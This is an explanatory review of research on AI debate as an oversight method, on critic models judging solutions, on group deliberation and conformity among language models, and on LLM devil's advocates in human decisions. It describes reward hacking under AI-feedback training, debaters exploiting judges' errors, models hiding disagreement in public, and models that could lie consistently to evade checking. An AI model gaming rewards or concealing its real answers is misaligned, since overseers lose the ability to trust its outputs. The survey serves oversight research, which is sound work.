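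A participant might believe that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. One item asks her to choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and moved on after deciding that such flights weren't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights in 1973 because of sonic booms. Its opponent replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't really exist.

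That reply would convince only someone who has never heard of Concorde. But the item also has weaknesses. By the honest debater's dates, the ban came three years before Concorde entered commercial service, so it is odd to speak of an existing market. There is also some truth in the false statement, because the United States funded a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the statements themselves and that no experts checked them.

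Among the 92 people who judged a pair of statements before and after reading a debate, the number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among another 80 people who took part in consultancy with the same model, the number who were right fell from 41 (51.3%) to 39 (48.8%), with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 switching away from it. Yet average confidence rose more in the consultancy group, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than in the debate group, where it rose from 58 to 68.

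The 16-point gain probably overstates debate's effect, because the debate group happened to start out below chance. Two other groups read debates and answered before moving on to a discussion, and their accuracy rose by 11 points (127 people) and 4 points (105 people). Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 answers changing from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. Chance alone would very rarely produce such an imbalance, so the benefit looks real, but 10 points is a better estimate of its size.

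In the group of 92, people who began with the false general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44% correct. More than half of them still chose the false statement after reading a debate that included the case against it.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. After the debate about American policy, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Of the 89 people in this version, 58.4% answered correctly. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, but this result was not significantly better than guessing. The score is close to that of people who judged the debated statements, but the margin of error on the difference, about 14 points either way, is too wide to show that the two are equal.

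### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific mainstream and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In 448 sessions, participants questioned two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite answers, and in another 448 they questioned a single copy. The AIs could cite reference sources.

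| Correct answers, before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream participants | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical participants | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream participants and sceptics. The improvements reported in the abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream participants and 4.7 for sceptics, are the margins by which debate beat consultancy, in which participants heard from a single adviser. The mainstream margin is larger because consultancy made those participants much less accurate. The sceptics' margin may be due to chance, since the paper's text gives p = 0.2, although a caption gives p < 0.01.

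The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as everyone else. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, which a sceptic may accept more easily than a firm believer in masks. The study therefore shows that debate can help people on both sides of a controversy, but it is weaker evidence that debate corrects false beliefs, which Carro and colleagues tested more directly.

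In the published version, Rahman and colleagues also had people judge claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The margin for COVID-19 was 10, so the margin for climate change was presumably nearer 4.

### What the second debater prevents

Both studies' results can show where the advantage over a single adviser comes from. The percentages below, derived from the published results, show how often people corrected an answer that was wrong at the start and how often they gave up one that was right.

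| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream participants, debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream participants, consultancy | 42% | 36% |

Single advisers corrected mistakes about as often as pairs of debaters did, but they also talked many more people out of correct answers. Adding a second debater prevented most of those errors.

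How much this matters depends on how often the single adviser is wrong. In both studies it defended the wrong answer half the time, which put consultancy at a disadvantage. People who simply believed an assistant that was right 90% of the time would also be right 90% of the time, well above the 70% that debate achieved on COVID-19 claims.

Debate made people's confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, 61% of answers after a debate were correct, rising to 75% among answers given with a confidence of at least 85.

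### When the judge knows which answer the AI prefers

The judge in these debates does not know which side the AI would have chosen, whereas users of an ordinary assistant usually do, because it has already given them its answer. Recchia and colleagues studied the second situation in the experiment on law, medicine and an invented language, in which people who consulted a model did worse than the model alone. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time.

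Before talking to the model, half of the participants read two arguments that it had written, one for each answer. This amounts to a debate with one turn per side. These participants then moved less towards the model's own answer than the others did. On average, somebody who began at 50% would have ended at about 74% after reading both arguments and at about 83% otherwise. Those who read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

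But the model was wrong on only one question in four, so an advantage on those questions added little to the total. Accuracy was 73% for people who read both arguments and 69% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance, and neither group beat the model's 75%. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with model judges. Hearing the other side made the judges more accurate when the AI was wrong but less accurate when it was right.

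Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations after which people answered correctly even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40, the participants caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. That is encouraging, but this kind of checking works only on a model that contradicts itself. A model that held a consistent false belief or lied well would leave fewer clues.

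More time and access to the internet did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias is a likely reason.

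### Juries

Carro and colleagues tested the majority vote that Irving and colleagues had suggested for biased judges. They sorted 216 existing participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and counted their votes, without convening new juries. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and in 45 (62.5%) afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 33 groups (45.8%) and 47 groups (65.3%). Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy of any arrangement with human judges, but it beat a simple majority by only two groups.

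Voting amplifies the judges' individual tendencies, so it is a poor way to correct a mistake that most of them share. If three people decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. That is 65% when p is 60%, and 35% when p is 40%. The results fit this pattern. With weighted voting, groups in which most members started with the true general belief reached 86% accuracy, while groups in which most started with the false one reached 44%.

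Discussion did not improve accuracy either. In one version, small groups talked about the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Models as judges

Training an AI through debate would take far more verdicts than people could supply, so developers would need models to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy. Three small open models also became less accurate on average, but the drop was significant only for Gemma, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

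The small models' verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. The larger models probably already had most of the facts, so debate gave them little new information and could still mislead them.

Carro and colleagues imitated people with false beliefs by instructing models to hold such beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These numbers are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models to answer from their assigned point of view but also to change their minds if they met strong enough reasons, so a model that stayed wrong may only have been following instructions. Rahman and colleagues gave their model judges human-like personas as well as beliefs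 and got a much better result, with 78.5% accuracy after debate compared with 70.1% for people.

Panels of models did better when their members differed. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with true beliefs and some with false ones, discuss each debate until they agreed, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for copies in the majority, so the size of each side mattered more than its arguments. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from several models, who did not have to agree. Those judges also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas made the difference.

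## Models that debate or criticise one another

When no person is judging, "debate" can refer to two different arrangements. In one, models argue before a judge model, and developers use its verdicts as training rewards to make those rewards more accurate. In the other, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the group usually settles on a final answer by vote. This second arrangement is meant to get a better answer to a single question, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the first.

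### Giving the judge a critic

Developers often train models on AI feedback, in which a judge model's scores replace human ratings. If the judge approves wrong answers, the model learns to produce more of them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic makes the judge more accurate. A strong model solved a problem, then acted as critic, reading the solution and stating whether it agreed. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in grids, all with known answers, so the researchers could check every verdict.

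The study compared debate with a consultant that gives its own solution and defends it unopposed. This comparison is fairer than assigning the consultant an answer that is wrong half the time, because nobody using a model for real work would tell it to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. When free to choose their answers, the strong models in the study were wrong only 26% to 40% of the time. The critic could also choose its side, so the comparison isolates what a critic adds.

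The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores, including those for maths problems that *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added in June. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores between 0 and 1, one for identifying right solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. If 60% of solutions were right, a judge that approved everything would be 60% accurate but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

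| Task, solver and judge | Debate | Consultancy | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Logic: Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
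| Maths: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight pairings as successes because debate clearly beat consultancy in them. The comparison with seeing the solution alone, in the last column, is a harder test. In maths, judges did worse after hearing a consultant defend its solution than after seeing the solution alone, which explains part of debate's lead over consultancy there. With gpt-oss on maths, debate did no better than the solution alone. In the other four successes, debate beat both alternatives. In the three of these from the original study, the gain came largely from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, with a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy.

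One reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, and consultancy makes judges agree too often. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which was higher under debate than under consultancy by about 11 points on both logic pairings, 8 on code with the stronger Qwen pair, and 3 and 5 on the two successful maths pairings. They accepted a second objection from the same reader, that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the original proposal for debate, in which each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, but they do show that a second opinion can help a weak judge.

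The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and only if the judge checked the critique. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge on code worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, when it mostly summarised the critique instead. Even the stronger Qwen judge depended heavily on its critic. Its recall, the share of cases it correctly identified, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Part of that gap arises because critics make more mistakes on harder problems, but the researchers suspect that the judge often accepted the critic's verdict without checking it.

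A judge shown only the solution and the critic's first message did about as well as one shown the whole debate, so further argument added no measurable benefit. A single independent critique therefore seems to be enough for checking finished answers, and it takes less computation.

### Training against a critic

More accurate verdicts on a fixed set of answers don't guarantee better training, because the model changes in response to the judge. The model may learn to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. A judge that was reliable at the start can become unreliable during training.

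In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25, so either could gain only at the other's expense. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, not for this training.

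Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and held accuracy near its peak. Peak accuracy on unseen problems was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points).

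The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because on a task with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop. The evidence comes from four debate runs and three ordinary ones. Kenton and colleagues note that their statistics overstate how certain the higher peak is, because repeated attempts at one question are treated as independent.

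They also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. In another test they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before giving a verdict. Letting the solver reply to the critic improved both the weakened judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy, although a reply had made no difference with the normal judge. So the finding that one critique is enough may not hold for training with very weak judges.

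Kenton and colleagues compare their experiments with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also found that debate training improved a model's answers in mathematics. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve, so they limited how long it could reason to leave room for improvement. Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's errors, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques to keep the game balanced.

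Both groups worked on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers would need debate most for tasks without such answers, such as evaluating a research plan, where a judge has less to check a persuasive argument against.

### Forecasts revised in groups

The second kind of debate needs no judge and no training. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three models answered 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one of them. Each model gave a probability on its own, read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, then gave a new probability. The median counted as the group's forecast.

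Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better. If a model gives rain an 80% chance, the loss is 0.22 (−ln 0.8) when it rains and 1.61 (−ln 0.2) when it stays dry. A 50% forecast gives 0.69 either way. Log loss penalises a confident mistake far more than a cautious one.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
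|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models, information split between them | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies, information split between them | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

When groups of different models had the same information, discussion reduced log loss by 4%, which is like raising the probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8% on a typical question. Groups of three copies of one model did slightly worse after discussion, though the difference could be chance. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies share the same biases and errors, so reading another copy's forecast gives a model little new information.

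The gain in mixed groups is also uncertain. The researchers ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Mixed groups with split information also had a lower loss before any discussion than the other mixed groups had after it. The researchers used the extra information to test whether models gain by pooling what they know, but it made no clear difference to accuracy even when models worked alone. The gain may instead arise because different models make different mistakes and can catch some of each other's, but this study can't confirm that.

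It also leaves out the obvious alternative of using the same effort to collect more independent forecasts. Discussion doubled the number of forecasts per question, from three to six.

### Discussion or a vote

Like a jury, a group of models can be more accurate than its members just by voting, if each member is usually right. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much discussion adds to voting on seven sets of questions. Single answers from a small Qwen model were right 72% of the time on average. Five copies that discussed the questions reached 74% under the best of nine arrangements, while a simple vote on their first answers reached 77%. With a Llama model, the corresponding figures were 62%, 70% and 72%.

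Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model's belief amounts to three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads an answer from another copy of itself and adds a point for whatever that copy chose. If the copy is right, which happens 60% of the time, the model's belief in the right answer rises to 4/6, or 67%. If the copy is wrong, it falls to 3/6, or 50%. The average is still 60% (0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6). In this kind of process, called a martingale, individual models change their answers, but discussion doesn't make them more accurate on average.

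This result assumes that models only count answers. If a sound argument persuades them more often than a bad one, discussion can improve accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the proof with one by Hu and colleagues (2025), who treat models as inferring the ideas behind one another's answers. They show that discussion can then beat the first vote under certain conditions. The two proofs don't contradict each other, and experiments have to settle which one better describes real models.

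Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared discussion with voting, using 23 small open models. Three models discussing a question for three rounds produce nine answers, so each vote used nine independent answers. On academic multiple-choice questions, a single model was right 69.9% of the time, a discussion 76.5% and a vote 76.8%. On common-sense questions, the figures were 72.6%, 78.3% and 80.6%. Discussion used 3.4 times as much text in total as voting, because each model had to reread the others' answers in every round.

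In debate, models changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as right answers to wrong ones, mostly in the first exchange. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. But the mixed teams scored 88.4% after debate, while a vote on nine independent answers from the same members scored 89.4%. Mixing models was useful, but a vote without debate was enough to get the benefit. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting, with many wins and losses that cancel out, so the difference is probably small in either direction.

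Some of debate's poor reputation comes from a software problem. A long discussion can fill the space a system allows for a model's text. The model then returns an empty answer, which the scorer marks wrong. In one comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, discussion trailed voting by 1.84 points before they fixed this problem and by 0.06 afterwards. Their models were also small, and larger ones may make better use of criticism.

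### When the majority is wrong

Discussion can help most when the initial majority is wrong but at least one member of the group has the right answer or a decisive clue, because a vote would pick the wrong answer. Pressure to conform also does the most harm in these cases.

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room, following his instructions, had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a similar test of twelve language models. The six that usually solved the tasks when working alone conformed only 10.4% of the time. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for models in general. This can be sensible, because an unsure model has more reason to treat other answers as evidence, but it makes less sense if those answers come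 from copies that share its errors.

Unanimous opposition seems to sway a model more than the number of opponents does. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had four copies of a model discuss moral dilemmas. The more capable models held their position against a majority but gave way when all three others opposed them. The dilemmas had no correct answer, so giving way wasn't necessarily a mistake. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles with a single solution and found that majority pressure suppressed corrections. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a model's accuracy fell as misleading peers became more numerous, more capable or more long-winded.

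A model that switches to the majority's answer may not have fully abandoned its first one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity on questions that need two steps, such as identifying a country and then naming its capital. Scripted peers all gave an answer based on the wrong intermediate step. When they switched to their peers' answer, three of the four models tested still represented their original step internally, alongside the one behind the peers' answer. A unanimous group of models may therefore disagree more than its answers show, and counting those answers would overstate how many models the arguments had persuaded.

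Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer an explanation of when a correct minority can win. Their mathematical model uses three rates:

- *c* is how often a model that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often such a model also adopts that answer privately.
- *γ* is how much more often models that see disagreement switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

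If almost everyone starts out wrong, the size of the correct minority is multiplied by 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ* each round, where *c* is the share of disagreements that models hide. The minority grows only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*), which is about 0.55 when *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5. With those values, it grows by 5% a round if models hide half their disagreements and shrinks by 6% if they hide 60%.

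The researchers estimated these rates by giving each model in a group different clues and comparing its public answers with those it gave when told that nobody would see them. These private answers may not reveal what a model believes. Still, the results mostly fitted the theory. Groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their limit, on the researchers' own task and on two of three other problem sets. Instructions to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement, while instructions to value cohesion increased it. When the researchers forced models to hide every disagreement, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. Forcing them to reveal every disagreement helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private.

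Models that reason at length before answering voiced disagreement more often, but they were also more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately. Discussion helped them more when reasoning was switched off. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion.

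## AI devil's advocates in group decisions

Groups of people, like groups of models, can make bad decisions when members hide their doubts. One remedy is to appoint somebody to argue against whatever the group favours. The Catholic Church began appointing someone to argue against candidates for sainthood in 1587 and kept the traditional post of devil's advocate until 1983, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Businesses later adopted the practice. The role can make a person unpopular, which is one reason researchers have tried giving it to a language model.

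### Real and role-played dissent

Early research favoured devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe a similar advantage over following an expert's plan. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found that middle managers made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they sought consensus, though they accepted those decisions less readily.

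These comparisons show that a devil's advocate can be better than no challenge. Nemeth tested whether one is as good as a person who really disagrees. In her first experiment, participants who all favoured a low sum discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The messages they read from the rest of the group were scripted, and in them one member argued for a high sum. Some participants believed that this was the member's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The member's arguments were identical in both cases.

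Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced real dissent considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position, so the exercise had strengthened their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried to make the role-play more convincing. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants listed as many solutions as they could. When the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate, participants either didn't know what she really thought, knew that she privately agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. They came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, after hearing an authentic dissenter who hadn't been assigned the role than after hearing any of the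 devil's advocates, including the one who believed her own argument.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone initially favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they favoured. Confidence explained part of the effect, presumably because people who are less sure look harder for reasons they might be wrong.

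These findings are consistent with Schwenk's, since a devil's advocate can be worse than a real dissenter and still better than no dissenter. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues looked at which information people sought, so neither showed that authentic dissent makes final decisions more accurate.

### Why an assigned objection can backfire

Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone who is acting. They can't tell how her words relate to her beliefs, and they have no reason to try to change her mind. But they can still think of replies to her arguments, and doing so may convince them that they were right all along.

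An assigned objection also gives the group less information than a sincere one. A colleague who usually judges plans well gives the group some evidence just by opposing one, as the loan officer's opinion did for the AI. A devil's advocate opposes every plan, so the group can learn only from her arguments, not from the fact that she objects.

This can't be the whole explanation, however. In one version of the 2001 experiment, everyone knew the devil's advocate believed her own argument, so her opinion was as informative as the authentic dissenter's. The experimenter's request must have changed how people interpreted the same words. Perhaps they no longer saw a disagreement they had to resolve. That would be a problem for AI devil's advocates, which object because someone has told them to.

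### Objecting to the AI or to the group

The first controlled test of a language model as a devil's advocate involved groups that were already receiving predictions from another AI model. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant read a defendant's profile and made a prediction, then saw the prediction of a computer model called RiskComp. The group discussed the case in a text chat, everyone predicted again, and the majority's answer became the group's decision.

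The researchers deliberately made RiskComp flawed by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten prior offences from its training data, and it did badly on such defendants. It was right in 75% of the practice cases, which included none of these defendants, but its accuracy averaged about 56% in the cases that groups then judged together. The practice cases therefore gave participants reason to trust it too much.

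Most groups also had a devil's advocate based on GPT-3.5, in one of four versions. Each version objected either to RiskComp's prediction or to the view most of the group had started with, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. In the interactive versions, the model first checked whether a participant's message analysed the case, then whether it supported the position under attack. If the message did both, the model challenged its reasoning.

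Only the interactive advocate that objected to RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). For right-or-wrong decisions, that is at most about seven percentage points, or one extra correct decision in 15. The result is fragile (p = 0.047) and would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four versions. The advocate also didn't significantly reduce reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions. Most of the improvement came on the kinds of defendants RiskComp was trained on, although groups needed help most with the others. Chiang and colleagues point out that they hadn't told the advocate about the gap in RiskComp's training data.

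The model's objections to the majority had no clear effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that its arguments weren't persuasive enough, or that the challenge hurt people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Nemeth's work suggests that the groups may have been busy defending their own position.

Some of the benefit of the advocate that opposed RiskComp may also have come from encouraging groups that already distrusted a weak adviser. When the majority agreed with RiskComp, both kinds of advocate argued for the same answer. They differed only when the majority disagreed with RiskComp, and then the advocate that opposed RiskComp sided with the majority, whereas people expect a devil's advocate to challenge the majority.

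The most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest. They wrote about 200 words more than groups without an advocate, but found their teammates' information less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4). Anyone who chose between these systems based on users' ratings of the discussion would probably reject the one that made groups more accurate.

### When the dissenter has less power

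In Chiang's groups everyone had equal standing. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could help someone with good reason to keep quiet. They divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a team leader to promote and a contractor to hire. Instructions steered the seniors towards safe choices and the junior towards bold ones. The juniors also believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

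Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument or question after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they could not tell which objections came from the junior. The researchers expected this to make juniors feel safer.

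| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the discussion (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Feeling safe to disagree (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the AI only raised its own counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, apparently because they were no longer the only ones disagreeing. When they could also send it arguments privately, they felt less safe than with no AI at all. The seniors often ignored the AI, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." That did little harm when the argument was the AI's own, but a junior who had supplied the argument watched the group dismiss her opinion and couldn't defend it as hers. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while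 writing private messages, then wait for the AI's next turn.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the private channel increased participation, but the evidence for this is weak. Juniors typed more characters without sending more messages, and the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for a loss of safety is stronger, though only 12 juniors used the channel.

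The private channel also reversed Nemeth's experiment. She presented scripted arguments as someone's real opinion and found that they made people think. Here the system presented the junior's own position as a machine's. The junior's instructions had given her that position, so her dissent wasn't fully authentic, but the seniors had no chance to treat it as a colleague's opinion.

Neither version increased the junior's influence much. About 80% of the decisions matched the seniors' preferences. Juniors could therefore feel better about a discussion without having much effect on its outcome. This doesn't mean that the groups decided badly, because the tasks had no right answers.

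### One dissenting adviser

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a majority gets its power from being unanimous. A single challenger can free others to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found something similar when every adviser was an AI.

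Their main experiment involved 260 people in Japan, who worked alone. Each made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people on speed dates would want to meet again. They then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answers. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of their predictions. No one instructed the models to disagree, but they sometimes did because each was trained on a different random sample of the data.

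With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not change significantly. Five advisers did not significantly improve on one in any task.

The table shows what happened with three advisers when a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| | Wrong answers corrected, panel unanimous | Wrong answers corrected, one adviser dissenting | Right answers kept, panel unanimous | Right answers kept, one adviser dissenting |
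|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, people kept only about a fifth of their correct answers. When one adviser agreed with them, they kept 60%. But dissent also made people less likely to accept good advice. In these cases of initial disagreement, final accuracy was no higher when an adviser dissented, and on incomes it was slightly lower (51% compared with 57%). The dissenting adviser reduced overreliance and increased underreliance by similar amounts.

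Tsuchiya and Baba interpret the effect of unanimity as partly social conformity and partly sensible counting of the advisers' answers. The counting explanation deserves a good deal of weight. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. It therefore makes sense to follow a unanimous answer much more readily. But the advisers in the study had learned from the same 500 cases and probably shared some errors, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

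People may have discounted split panels too much. On the income task, they switched to a two-to-one majority's answer 44% of the time and to a single adviser's answer 54% of the time, although simple counting would give both the same weight. The other two tasks show the same pattern, with smaller gaps on reoffending. The comparison is rough, since advisers probably disagree more often about hard cases.

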